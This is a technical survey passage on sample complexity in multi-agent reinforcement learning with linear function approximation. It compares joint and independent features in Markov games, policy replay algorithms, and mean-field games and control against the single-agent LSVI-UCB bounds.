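1. With one player, does the model become a linear MDP? If it becomes something narrower, the comparison is unfair to the single-agent result.
2. What are the powers of d, H and 1/ε? LSVI-UCB needs d³H⁴/ε² episodes, and the best possible leading term is d²H³/ε².
3. Does the sample count grow with the number of actions? For LSVI-UCB it does not.
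4. Is the count polynomial in the number of players m?
5. Does the algorithm run in polynomial time?
6. Which equilibrium does it find, and is the resulting policy Markov, so that each player's choice depends only on the current state and not on the history?

If a model includes every linear MDP as its one-player case, the single-agent lower bound also applies to it, so no algorithm can improve on a sample complexity of d²H³/ε² in general.

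### Joint features

The most direct extension treats the joint action as a single action. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this for two-player zero-sum games. Its feature map φ(s,a,b) depends on both players' actions, and the rewards and transitions are linear in it. If the second player has only one action, the model is a linear MDP, so it passes the first test.

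Old data stay valid here because the features include the other player's action, so the learner, which controls both players during learning, can run the same ridge regression as LSVI-UCB. It runs the regression twice at each step, adding a bonus to one estimate to get an upper estimate Q̄ of the first player's Q-function and subtracting a bonus from the other to get a lower estimate Q̲. Q̄ is optimistic for the first player, who wants a high value, and Q̲ is optimistic for the second, who wants a low value.

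The following table shows what can go wrong when each player solves the game separately using their own estimate. Each entry gives the range between Q̲ and Q̄ for one state, and player 1 picks the row.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 |

Player 1 uses the upper values and picks a₁, which guarantees 0.5 under those values. Player 2 uses the lower values and picks b₁, which seems to concede no more than 0.4. If the true value of (a₁, b₁) is 0.5, its upper and lower values close in on 0.5, and the players keep choosing it and appear to be close to equilibrium. But they never try (a₂, b₁). If that pair is worth 1, player 2's policy is easy to exploit, because player 1 could switch to a₂ and get 1.

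Xie and colleagues instead treat Q̄ and Q̲ as the two players' objectives in a single game and compute a CCE. In the example, every CCE has player 1 choosing a₂ and player 2 choosing b₁ with probability at least 5/9, so the players soon learn the value of (a₂, b₁).

Let σ be the CCE at state s, and let V̄(s) be the average of Q̄ under σ. The CCE condition for player 1 implies that V̄(s) is at least the average of Q̄(s,a′,b) for any fixed action a′, where b is drawn from player 2's marginal of σ. So V̄ is at least what player 1 could earn with a best response. Similarly, V̲ is at most what player 1 earns when player 2 best responds. The difference V̄ − V̲ therefore bounds how much the two players together could gain by deviating. It obeys the same recursion as the regret of LSVI-UCB, with 4β times the uncertainty at each step in place of 2β. A Nash equilibrium of the two-objective game would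 also work, but computing a CCE takes only a linear program.

The covering argument for LSVI-UCB in a linear MDP relies on nearby Q-functions having nearby maxima, but with several agents, CCE values can jump when payoffs change slightly. For example, if player 2 is almost indifferent between an action worth 0 to player 1 and another worth 1, a tiny change in player 2's payoffs can move player 1's value from 0 to 1. However, a CCE of one game is still an approximate CCE of any nearby game. Xie and colleagues therefore round the weights and the bonus matrix to a fixed grid before computing the CCE, so that only finitely many games can come up. The rounding takes about d² operations, and they leave open whether a better proof could do without it. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) avoids the jumps by using a different solution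 concept, RQRE, which is unique and varies smoothly with the estimated payoffs.

The learner finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after d³H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithms (the paper states this as d³H⁵/ε² time steps). This is LSVI-UCB's rate, which does not depend on the number of actions, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The learner can also judge its policies by computing V̄ − V̲, and return the pair with the smallest difference. The rate has the same excess factor of dH that later algorithms removed for linear MDPs when K is large. For zero-sum linear mixture games, Chen, Zhou and Gu reached d²H³/ε² soon afterwards.

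For two players, then, the extension costs almost nothing in the formula. The cost is in d.

### Why joint features get expensive

Without prior knowledge of the transitions, a tabular game needs one joint feature for each state and each combination of actions, so d = S·A_1·A_2⋯A_m. With 10 states and four players who have five actions each, d is 10 × 5⁴ = 6,250. If each player's features depend only on the state and their own action, the dimension is 10 × 5 = 50 per player. With ten players, the joint dimension is almost 98 million and the individual one is still 50. The exponential growth of the joint dimension with the number of players is called the "curse of multiagency" or "curse of multiagents".

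The curse applies to features that assume nothing about the game. The transition table of a 10-state game has 10 columns, so its rank is at most 10 however many players there are. With four players, someone who already knew the dynamics could write joint features with d at most 14, including one for each player's reward. Large games can also have few joint features if the players' actions only change the probabilities of a handful of outcomes. But people rarely know such features in advance, and without them the number of features again grows with the product of the action counts.

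Several papers still use joint features. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023) extended them to many players with general rewards through Nash Q-learning, which requires computing a Nash equilibrium at each state, a computationally hard problem. Ni and coauthors (2022) learned the features as well, and their sample count contains the square of the number of joint actions. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that separate features for each player depart from the usual linear MDP setting. Joint features also let researchers reuse single-agent tools almost unchanged. For example, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) explores a linear Markov game by running LSVI-UCB with all rewards set to zero, and its sample count depends on d but not on the number of states.

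### Independent features

In an independent linear Markov game, each player i has a feature map φ_i(s,a_i) of the state and that player's own action. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, and Wang and colleagues proposed versions of this model at the same time. In its simplest form, for any fixed policies π_{−i} of the other players,

E[P_h(s′|s,a_1,…,a_m)] = ⟨φ_i(s,a_i), μ_{i,h}(s′)⟩,

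where the average is over the other players' actions, and the expected reward is linear in the same way. The measures μ_{i,h} depend on π_{−i}. While the others keep their policies fixed, player i is in a linear MDP. When they change, player i moves to a different linear MDP with the same features. The dimension d is the largest number of features that any player has.

In a congestion game, for example, each of m drivers picks a set of road segments, and the payoff from a segment depends on how many drivers use it. With ten segments, a driver can have up to 1,024 choices, so four drivers can have about 10¹² joint actions. But a driver's expected payoff is a sum over the chosen segments, with one number for each segment that depends on what the others do, so ten features per driver are enough to represent it.

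The condition cannot hold for all policies of the other players unless the game is very small. Wang and colleagues call such games "essentially tabular". If another player's action affects player i at state x, then changing that player's policy only at x can change player i's expected rewards or next-state probabilities there, while leaving them the same in every other state. Both versions are linear in φ_i, so their difference is a linear function of φ_i that is zero everywhere except at x. The functions obtained this way for different states are linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent functions, so at most d states at each step can have any real interaction.

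The definitions therefore restrict the policies for which linearity must hold. Wang and colleagues require it for linear argmax policies, in which each player takes the action with the largest φ_iᵀw for some weight vector w. Cui and colleagues require it for the policies that their algorithm evaluates. Their assumption is harder to check than the linear MDP assumption, because whether a game satisfies it depends on the algorithm and perhaps on the run.

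With one player, there are no other policies to restrict, and the test is easy to pass. Cui and colleagues' model becomes an approximately linear MDP. Wang and colleagues' condition, as printed, matches that of a linear MDP when m = 1, apart from a constant in the normalisation, although they describe it as strictly weaker. It requires a linear backup for every bounded function of the next state, and applying this to the function that is H on a set of states and 0 elsewhere shows that the transition probabilities are linear.

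### Why the regression fails, and policy replay

Suppose player 1 chooses between two roads, and road A pays 1 if player 2 stays off it and 0 otherwise. Player 2 also takes road A for the first 100 episodes in which player 1 does, then switches to road B for good. After ten more trips on road A, ridge regression with λ = 1 estimates its value at 10/111, or 0.09, although it is now worth 1. The uncertainty is down to about 0.095, so the bonus covers the error only if β is at least 9.6. The old data accurately describe the linear MDP that player 1 faced before player 2 switched, which is different from the current one.

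Policy replay solves this by storing old policies instead of old data. To estimate player i's Q-function at step h, the players pick a stored policy at random and all follow it for the first h − 1 steps, which takes them to the states that earlier exploration reached. At step h, player i takes an action from the stored policy, while the other players use their current policies. The regression uses only these fresh transitions, which cover the directions player i has explored and reflect the other players' current behavior. The estimated value function for step h + 1 is also fixed before the fresh data arrive, which removes the dependence that LSVI-UCB needs a covering argument to handle.

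In Cui and colleagues' algorithm, the players work backwards from the last step, as in value iteration, and go through T rounds at each step. In every round, each player estimates an optimistic Q-function by replay, then uses a no-regret algorithm to shift probability towards actions with high estimates. This guarantees that, over the T rounds, each player does nearly as well on average as with the best single action. The average of the T joint policies is therefore an approximate CCE, meaning that no player could do much better by always playing one fixed action. Using an algorithm that also protects against swapping one action for another gives a CE, with an extra factor of A, the largest action count, in the bound.

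No player builds a table of joint actions. The players need a shared random seed, so they can all replay the same policy, and about one bit of communication each time they update. They store a new policy only when it has added enough information, which happens at most about mHd times.

### What replay costs

The algorithm finds a Markov coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) after m⁴d⁴H¹⁰/ε⁴ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For m = 1, d = H = 10 and ε = 1, this comes to 10¹⁴ episodes, compared with 10⁷ for LSVI-UCB and 10⁵ for the best possible leading term.

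The episode count is the product of five factors, because the algorithm collects N separate episodes for each of the m players, H steps, T rounds and about mHd updates. The no-regret algorithm loses about H/√T per step, or H²/√T per episode, so T has to be about H⁴/ε². Dividing the count by the other four factors leaves N ≈ m²d³H⁴/ε², which is m² times the number of episodes LSVI-UCB needs for its whole run. In effect, the algorithm does a new single-agent learning run in every round and then discards the data. The count grows like 1/ε⁴ because T and N each grow like 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 16, compared with 4 for LSVI-UCB.

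Most of this is unnecessary with one player. Cui and colleagues adapt their algorithm to that case, and the count becomes d⁴H⁶/ε², or 10¹⁰ in the example, which is still a thousand times LSVI-UCB's.

Wang and colleagues reached a rate of 1/ε² with a similar algorithm but a different technique. Their basic version refreshes its data at every iteration and also has a rate of 1/ε⁴. The faster version, AVLPR, keeps the current policy until the data have changed substantially, which happens only about log T times in T iterations. The no-regret step must draw every policy from the linear argmax class, so it adds random noise to the accumulated weights and takes the best action under the result.

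Their bound is m²d⁴H⁶A⁵/ε². The factor A⁵ comes from exploring by choosing actions uniformly at random at the step being learned. It is 3,125 with five actions and about 10¹⁵ in the congestion game with 1,024 choices per driver. The bound therefore loses the main advantage of linear features, which is that they can handle a huge number of actions.

### The refinement of 2024

Dai, Cui and Du (2024), in *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation*, removed both defects. Their bound is m⁴d⁵H⁶/ε², with no power of A.

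Wang and colleagues used uniform exploration because their proof requires a guaranteed bound, fixed in advance, on how far each player is from a best response in every state. Getting such a bound from an ordinary no-regret algorithm amounts to solving an open problem in linear bandits with adversarial rewards. Dai and colleagues allow the bound to be random, as long as its average is small. Because a random bound is sometimes large, the players run the no-regret step several times and, in each state, keep the run with the smallest total bound over all players. By Markov's inequality, each run has at least an even chance of a total below twice the average. The chance that none of 20 runs has a total that low is less than one in a million. All players have to keep the same run in a given state, because each player's bound is valid only against the policies the others used in that run.

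The other difficulty is that estimates for rarely tried actions can occasionally be on the order of the number of rounds. Using a single bonus large enough for the worst of them would make the rate much worse. Dai and colleagues vary the bonus by action, so only the rarely tried actions get the large correction.

Fan and coauthors (2024) reached m²d²H⁶/ε² at about the same time, but they assumed stronger access, a simulator that the learner can restart from any state it has already visited.

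| Work | Features | Finds | Sample complexity | One player, d = H = 10, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | joint | Nash, two-player zero-sum | d³H⁴/ε² | 10⁷ |
| Cui and colleagues | independent | Markov CCE | m⁴d⁴H¹⁰/ε⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Wang and colleagues | independent | Markov CCE | m²d⁴H⁶A⁵/ε² | 3 × 10¹³ (A = 5) |
| Dai and colleagues | independent | Markov CCE | m⁴d⁵H⁶/ε² | 10¹¹ |
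| Fan and coauthors | independent | CCE, with a simulator | m²d²H⁶/ε² | 10⁸ |

The bound of Dai and colleagues also hides a factor of log S, as they say in a footnote. This hardly matters for a finite game, since the natural logarithm of the number of legal Go positions is only about 392. But with infinitely many states the factor makes the bound infinite, while the bound for LSVI-UCB has no log S factor.

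Independent features give a better bound than joint ones only when there are enough players. In the game with 10 states and five actions per player, with H = 10 and ε = 1, two players have a joint dimension of 250. The joint-feature bound of Xie and colleagues is then about 1.6 × 10¹¹ episodes, while the independent-feature bound of Dai and colleagues is 5 × 10¹⁵. If a joint-feature bound of the same form held for more players, it would be 2.4 × 10¹⁵ with four players, still below the 8 × 10¹⁶ for independent features. The joint bound would be the larger one from five players on, and at ten it would be larger by a factor of about 3 billion. The linear bounds are all loose here, since the game is tabular. Cui and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each have a tabular algorithm that finds a Markov CCE in S²AH⁶/ε² episodes, or 5 × 10⁸ for any number of players.

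### Weaker conditions and other goals

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, DOPMD, for games in which the players' Q-functions are linear but adding exploration bonuses would break the linearity, as under linear Bellman completeness. These include linear quadratic games, the multi-player version of the linear quadratic regulator. Instead of adding a bonus in each state, each player keeps a probability distribution over whole policies and estimates the value of every policy by exploring where the estimates differ most. The number of samples needed is polynomial and grows as 1/ε⁴, but Wang and colleagues list better computational efficiency as a goal for future work.

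DOPMD also finds a weaker equilibrium. No player gains by switching to another policy in a given class, but a player might gain by switching to one outside it. Wang and colleagues give a game in which the class contains every Markov policy and no player gains by switching within it, but a player can gain at least H/4 by switching to a policy outside it. A player who remembers the history can gain in such a game by inferring from the others' early actions which of their policies they drew.

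In Markov potential games, single-agent algorithms can be used directly to find a Nash equilibrium. These games have a potential, a single function of everyone's policies that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes policy. Games in which all players share the same reward are an example. Cui and colleagues let the players take turns. With the others' policies fixed, each player faces a linear MDP and can use any linear MDP algorithm to find a near-best response. The player with the most to gain then switches if the gain exceeds about ε/2, and the process repeats. Every switch raises the potential by a constant fraction of ε, and the potential can't exceed mH, so there are at most about mH/ε rounds.

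The total sample complexity is m²H/ε times that of solving one linear MDP. This gives m²d⁴H⁷/ε³ with Cui and colleagues' solver, and would give m²d³H⁵/ε³ with LSVI-UCB when the features are exact. Any more sample-efficient algorithm for linear MDPs would also lower the total. In congestion games, each player solves a linear bandit, and the sample complexity is m²F²/ε³, where F is the number of road segments.

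### Robust games

In a robust game, each player plans for the worst transition probabilities within some distance of a nominal model. The worst case is not linear in the features even when the nominal model is. Zheng and Lin obtained regret proportional to d√K for this problem with joint features, but d is again the product of the action counts. They also need an extra assumption about the smallest value in the game.

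*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) uses independent features. With a simulator, its method finds an approximate CCE from d³H⁹/ε⁴ samples. Without a simulator, its regret over K episodes is of order dAH²√K, where A is the largest action count. As printed, neither rate contains a power of m, and the regret grows more slowly with d than LSVI-UCB's d^(3/2)H²√K.

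The comparison is less favourable than it looks for two reasons. First, the players in the online version collect data from altered transition probabilities inside the uncertainty set as well as from the nominal environment, which a real system may not allow. Second, Gai and Shi assume linearity for every joint policy. The argument about changing one player's policy in one state then shows that the other players' actions can affect a given player in at most d states per step, even though the state space may be infinite, as they say. Their claim to break the curse of multiagency for large state spaces is therefore weaker than the corresponding claim of Dai and colleagues, whose assumption covers only the policies that the algorithm may produce. In May 2026 Gai and Shi still cited Dai and colleagues for the best dependence on the number of actions in ordinary linear Markov games.

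### Which gaps are necessary

With many players and general rewards, algorithms have to settle for a CCE, because finding a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples in the number of players m. The sample count for finding a CCE doesn't have to scale with the product of the players' action counts. V-learning, a 2021 algorithm for tabular games, finds one in only SAH⁵/ε² episodes, although its policies depend on the history.

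Some coordination during learning also appears to be necessary. Wang and colleagues cite a lower bound by Liu and coauthors showing that a player who faces arbitrary opponents can have regret exponential in H, measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight. Xie and colleagues have a version of their algorithm for an arbitrary opponent, with regret √(d³H⁴K), but it guarantees the first player only the value of the Nash equilibrium, however badly the opponent plays.

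In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) study infinite-horizon games with discounted rewards. Assuming that PPAD problems take close to exponential time, they prove that players who independently run the same algorithm cannot find an accurate CCE in polynomial time, whatever the discount factor. They also give an algorithm that finds one in sub-exponential time. The hardness result does not apply to policy replay, whose players are not independent in this sense because they share random seeds and hold their policies fixed while others collect data.

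Nobody has shown that the high powers of m, d and H are necessary. The papers on independent features prove upper bounds, and the only lower bound that applies directly is the single-agent d²H³/ε². Fan and coauthors' d² dependence suggests that the fifth power of d in the online bound comes from the difficulty of exploring while other agents learn, or from the proofs, rather than from the equilibrium itself. Dai and colleagues list improving the powers of m, d and H, and removing log S, as open problems.

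The tabular theory is further along. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm called Q-FTRL, which chooses adaptively where to sample, is minimax-optimal for finding Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. For games with more players and general rewards, its sample count is still above the lower bound. The monograph conjectures that the lower bound is right, because V-learning already matches the bound's linear dependence on the largest action count, although its sample count grows with a higher power of H.

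## Judging mean-field extensions

The bounds for independent features still contain powers of the number of players, m, and each player has its own policy to learn. For thousands of similar agents, such as the drivers in a city, theorists instead treat the agents as interchangeable and let their number grow to infinity, so that each agent responds only to the distribution of the others. A probability distribution over states then replaces the number of players in the problem.

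### The mean-field limit

All agents must follow the same rules, and the others may affect an agent only through how many of them are in each state. With N agents, let ρ_h be the fraction in each state at step h. An agent that takes action a in state s earns r_h(s,a,ρ_h) and moves according to P_h(·|s,a,ρ_h). If everybody plays the policy π, chance moves ρ_h by about 1/√N. In the limit of infinitely many agents it follows a deterministic path:

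ρ_{h+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_h(s) π_h(a|s) P_h(s′|s,a,ρ_h).

A single agent is too small to affect this path. Let J(π′; π) be the expected total reward of one agent who plays π′ while everyone else plays π. In a mean-field game the agents are selfish, and the goal is an ε-Nash equilibrium. This is a policy π whose exploitability, max_{π′} J(π′; π) − J(π; π), is at most ε. In mean-field control the agents cooperate, and the goal is the policy π that maximizes J(π; π).

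Suppose each agent goes to one of two locations and receives a reward of one minus the share of agents there. If a share p chooses location 1, the reward is 1 − p there and p at location 2. The only equilibrium is an even split, because otherwise anyone in the busier location would gain by moving. An even split also maximises the average reward, 2p(1 − p). Now suppose location 1 gives an extra reward of 0.2. In equilibrium p is 0.6 and the reward is 0.6 at both locations. The average reward peaks at 0.605, when p is 0.55, but selfish agents don't reach this split because they ignore the crowding they cause.

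An equilibrium of the mean-field limit is only an approximate equilibrium of the game with N agents. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, assume that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the population ρ, so they change by at most a constant times the change in ρ. They prove that exploitability in the finite game is then at most of order H²(1 − L^H)/((1 − L)√N), where L is the factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two populations. When the transitions don't depend on the population, L = 1 and the bound becomes H³/√N. With H = 10, H³/√N falls to 1 only when N reaches a million.

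If L is above 1, the required N can grow exponentially with H. Yardim and colleagues built a game with six states and two actions whose dynamics amplify any imbalance between two halves of the population. With infinitely many agents, the halves stay equal. With N agents, a chance imbalance of about 1/√N grows fivefold every two steps, so even a million agents are far from an even split after about nine steps. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, an agent can gain an amount proportional to H by deviating from the equilibrium of the infinite-population game.

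### Linear mean-field games

Zhang, Chen and Di (2024), in *Stochastic Semi-Gradient Descent for Learning Mean Field Games with Population-Aware Function Approximation*, carry the linear MDP over by letting its measures and reward vector depend on the population:

P(s′|s,a,ρ) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_ρ(s′)⟩ and r(s,a,ρ) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_ρ⟩.

The features φ stay the same. For any fixed ρ, the model is an ordinary linear MDP, so every policy has a Q-function linear in φ. The setting has discounted rewards and a stationary population. In an episodic version, the measures at step h would depend on ρ_h.

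The definition also requires μ_ρ(s′) = Ω_ρψ(s′), where ψ is a list of d₂ fixed distributions over states and Ω_ρ is an unknown matrix. If φ̄ is the average feature vector of the state-action pairs the agents choose, the next population is ⟨φ̄, Ω_ρψ(s′)⟩, which is linear in φ̄ and can be described by d₂ numbers. In the three-state problem, ψ can consist of the two measures. If half the agents choose pairs with features (1, 0) and half choose pairs with (0, 1), then φ̄ is (½, ½) and the next population is (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), whatever states the agents came from.

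This condition makes the model narrower than a linear MDP. With ρ fixed, the model has the form φᵀMψ with both φ and ψ known, whereas LSVI-UCB requires no knowledge of the measures. Zhang and colleagues list a linear MDP with population-independent transitions as an example of their class, taking ψ to be its measures. But their algorithm needs ψ as an input, so the agent would have to know those measures in advance.

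*Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games...* (Huang, He and Krause, 2024) uses transitions of the form φ(s,a)ᵀG(ρ)ψ(s′), where φ and the matrix G(ρ) are known and ψ is not. When G is constant, this is a linear MDP, so the comparison with the single-agent theory is fair. Because G is known and ψ is the same for every population, old data remain useful as the population changes. If the measures change with ρ in an unknown way, old data become outdated, as they do with independent features in Markov games.

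In the simplest case, only the rewards depend on the population, and the transitions are exactly those of a linear MDP. Agents can therefore explore once and reuse the data for every population. The same regression can also predict how the population is distributed, because the average of any function f over the population at step h + 1 is ⟨φ̄_h, ∫ f dμ_h⟩. If rewards depend only on the shares of agents in a few known regions, the learner can estimate those shares without estimating the transition probabilities, but it still has to find the equilibrium.

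### Why solving each fixed problem is not enough

An obvious method is to hold the population fixed, solve the resulting linear MDP, have every agent adopt the solution, and repeat. In the original two-location example, suppose 60% of the agents start at location 1. Location 1 then pays 0.4 and location 2 pays 0.6, so every agent's best response is to go to location 2. Now location 1 pays 1 and location 2 pays 0, so everyone goes back, and the population keeps switching forever. Each best response is exactly optimal against the population it was computed for, but exploitability is 1, the largest possible value, in every round after the first. A better linear MDP algorithm would find each best response sooner but would not stop the switching.

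Fictitious play, one of two standard changes that stop the cycle, has agents respond to the average of all past populations. The average share at location 1 is then 0.6, 0.3, 0.53, 0.4 and 0.52 over the first five rounds, and after t rounds it is within 0.4/t of one half.

The other change is to smooth the responses. Suppose agents choose each location with probability proportional to e^{reward/τ}. If everybody starts at location 1 and τ = 1, the share there goes from 1 to 0.27, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.53. Each round shrinks the distance from one half by a factor of at least 2τ, so the iteration is a contraction when τ is above ½. With a smaller τ the cycle returns. Smoothing also shifts the result. When location 1 has the extra reward of 0.2, the iteration with τ = 1 settles at a share of about 0.53 instead of the equilibrium share of 0.6. Yardim and colleagues point out that guarantees based on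 contraction generally need strong smoothing like this, which leaves a bias that more data cannot remove.

Monotonicity is the main alternative to contraction. It requires, for any two populations ρ and ρ′ over state-action pairs,

Σ_{s,a} (ρ(s,a) − ρ′(s,a)) (r(s,a,ρ) − r(s,a,ρ′)) ≤ 0,

which means that rewards tend to fall where the crowd grows. In the two-location game the sum is −2(p − p′)², so the condition holds. When rewards are monotone and transitions ignore the population, fictitious play and mirror descent reach the equilibrium, at least in the continuous-time versions that theorists have analysed. Mirror descent shifts each policy gradually towards actions with higher values instead of jumping to a best response. *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) studies a weaker form of monotonicity.

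Without such structure, finding an equilibrium is hard even when the game is fully known. Yardim and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even when the rewards are linear in the population and the transitions don't depend on it. This can be shown by a reduction from two-player games. Half the population starts in the role of each player, and every agent picks an action, moves to a state that records it, and earns its average payoff against the other half. An equilibrium of this two-step mean-field game is also an equilibrium of the two-player game, which is PPAD-complete to compute. Since these mean-field games have finitely many states and actions, they are also linear mean-field games. A polynomial-time algorithm for the whole linear class is therefore unlikely, even when the dynamics are those of a linear MDP.

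### Counting samples and ignoring computation

Much better results are possible if computing time doesn't matter. Huang, Yardim and He (2023), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner a finite class 𝓜 of candidate models that includes the true one. They also assume that the reward function is known and that transitions and rewards are Lipschitz in the population, with constants L_T and L_r. To collect data, a central controller assigns policy π to the population and another policy π′ to one agent, then observes that agent's trajectory. Much of the earlier work assumed a stronger simulator that returns data for any population, even one that no policy can produce.

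Their measure of difficulty is the mean-field model-based eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of triples (s,a,ρ) in which each triple can separate two candidate models that nearly agree on all the earlier ones. For models of the form φ(s,a,ρ)ᵀψ(s′) with known φ, the dimension is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. In tabular games it can be exponential in S, because the agents may behave differently under every possible population.

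The algorithm keeps every model whose likelihood on the data is close to the best. For control, it plays the policy with the highest value under any remaining model, which is optimism again. For a game, it guesses the equilibrium of one remaining model, then looks for the deviation that would gain most under any of them, and collects data on both policies. After enough rounds it returns the guess with the smallest optimistic exploitability. With total rewards of at most 1 and a dimension D, the number of trajectories is of order

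H³(1 + L_rH)²(1 + L_TH)² · [((1 + L_T)^H − 1)/L_T]² · D log|𝓜|/ε².

The factor in square brackets appears because an error in the predicted population at one step distorts the transitions at the next. With H = 10 and L_T = 1, its square is about a million. If each step shrinks the distance between populations by a factor L_Γ < 1 under every policy, the constant (1 + L_T/(1 − L_Γ))² replaces that square.

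A year later Huang and colleagues removed the exponential factor for games without assuming contraction. Their version of the dimension fixes a policy π and computes the population each candidate model gives under π. This turns each candidate into a single-agent model, and the dimension measures only the complexity of these single-agent models. It is at most SA for tabular games and of order d for their linear games, where d is the number of state-action features.

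Confirming an equilibrium requires evidence only about rewards under the crowd distribution it produces. In the two-location game, we can confirm that the even split is an equilibrium by observing the rewards at both locations when the crowd is evenly split, without knowing the rewards at a 90 to 10 split. More generally, if two models make nearly the same predictions when everybody plays an equilibrium of the first, that policy is also an approximate equilibrium of the second.

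The algorithm repeatedly picks a reference policy for the population and discards the candidates that mispredict what single agents then experience, aiming to discard half each time. Suppose first that under some policy, no group of agreeing candidates makes up more than half of those left. Testing that policy leaves only the candidates that agree with the truth, which are at most half.

The hard case is when every policy has such a majority group. The proof then constructs a "bridge policy", which is an approximate equilibrium of the central model in its own majority group. If that central model passes the test, the bridge policy is an approximate equilibrium of the true game and the search ends. If it fails, the whole majority fails with it. About log₂|𝓜| rounds are therefore enough, and the total is of order

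H⁷(1 + L_rH)² D log³|𝓜|/ε²

trajectories. This is the basis for their claim that mean-field games are not statistically harder than single-agent learning.

The claim depends on log|𝓜| being small. In a single-agent tabular problem, log|𝓜| is always polynomial in S, A and H, but in a mean-field game every population can have its own transition table. With 10 states and population shares rounded to multiples of 10%, there are 92,378 populations, and the bound contains the cube of a quantity that can be at least that large. Huang and colleagues respond that model classes are smaller in practice, for example when a neural network has a moderate number of parameters or when transitions depend only on the average state.

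They also acknowledge that the algorithm needs exponential computation. They offer a heuristic that calls an equilibrium solver once per candidate model and searches only among the resulting policies. They test it on a synthetic linear mean-field game, but the guarantee does not cover the heuristic.

A similar bound holds for populations with W types of agents. It has an extra factor of W² and depends on the sum of the types' feature dimensions rather than their product, as with independent features in Markov games.

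Mean-field control has no such shortcut. Huang and colleagues proved that it can require a number of samples exponential in S, even in the tabular case. Suppose agents reach a rewarding state only if the population is close to one unknown distribution, and no agent's own action makes any difference. In the game version, every policy is an equilibrium because one agent can't move the population. A cooperative learner, however, has to find that distribution among exponentially many well-separated ones, and it learns almost nothing from a wrong guess.

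### An algorithm that runs

SemiSGD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives up worst-case exploration for simplicity. One agent follows a single trajectory and keeps two vectors, θ for its Q-function ⟨φ, θ⟩ and η for the population ⟨ψ, η⟩. After seeing s, a, r, s′ and a′, it updates both with the same step size α:

θ ← θ − α φ(s,a)[⟨φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a′), θ⟩ − r],
η ← η − α[Gη − ψ(s′)], where G = ∫ψψᵀ.

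The algorithm then projects both vectors back onto their permitted ranges. Updating η takes at most about d₂² operations. Both estimates change gradually, so the agent never jumps to a full best response. In the analysis, the two updates together move towards the equilibrium, though neither necessarily does so alone.

The mean squared error of the parameters falls like log²T/T after T steps, so about 1/ε² samples give an error of ε. The proof requires Lipschitz rewards and transitions, a smoothed policy such as the one with τ above, and constants small enough for the learning dynamics to contract. It also assumes that the state distribution converges quickly to a stationary one under every policy, which in effect assumes that the agent sees enough of the problem without deliberate exploration. The combination lock shows why a worst-case guarantee cannot assume this. The rate contains 1/w²,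 where w is a problem-dependent constant, so it can't be expressed in d and H alone.

Without contraction, SemiSGD still converges to a neighbourhood of an equilibrium. If the game is not linear, it converges to a nearby point whose error is at most 2/(1 − max{γ, κ}) times the error of the best linear fit, apart from a factor on the population part, where κ < 1 measures how slowly the population settles. The theorem has min{γ, κ} instead of max{γ, κ}, but its inequalities give the max. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is at least 20.

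Zhang and colleagues tested SemiSGD on games of speed control, flocking and network routing. It was more stable than plain fixed-point iteration, and in the flocking game it was the only method that learned well with nearly greedy policies. For a fixed number of samples, fixed-point iteration improved steadily as it took fewer steps between switches, and with one step it becomes SemiSGD.

*Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for another gradual method, which limits how far each update can move the policy.

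### Mean-field control

In mean-field control, a change of policy also changes the population, so solving the linear MDP for a fixed population solves a different problem. The usual approach treats the distribution ρ as the state of a single planner, whose action is a policy for all the agents. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) develops this "lifted" problem in detail and emphasises that it is more than reinforcement learning with a larger state space.

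The lifted problem is usually a poor fit for linear MDP theory. Unless random shocks hit all agents together, ρ moves deterministically and can reach infinitely many values, so an exact linear MDP representation would need infinitely many features. The monograph's alternative is Q-learning on a grid of distributions. If the share of agents in each state is a multiple of 10%, the grid grows from 92,378 points for 10 states to about 20 million for 20 states. For linear-quadratic problems, the monograph also analyses policy gradient methods that don't need a grid.

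Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, instead approximate the cost and transition probabilities for each state-action pair as linear functions of known features of ρ. States and actions are finite, and each pair has its own regression, so the number of unknowns grows with SA. When the population has no effect, the model becomes a tabular MDP instead of a linear one.

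A coordinator who sees every agent can fit the regressions by ordinary least squares. Each agent can instead learn from its own transitions and the observed population, but then the agents need a shared source of randomness for exploration. If they randomise independently, the population follows a fixed path and may never visit informative distributions.

The guarantees bound the loss of the resulting policy and are not regret rates. One part of the loss comes from the misfit of the linear model, which Bayraktar and Kara do not assume to be exact, and the other from applying an infinite-population solution to finitely many agents. The second part can be large in small teams. For example, if agents in the same place should spread evenly over two locations and each tosses a coin to choose one, infinitely many agents split exactly evenly, but two agents end up together half the time.

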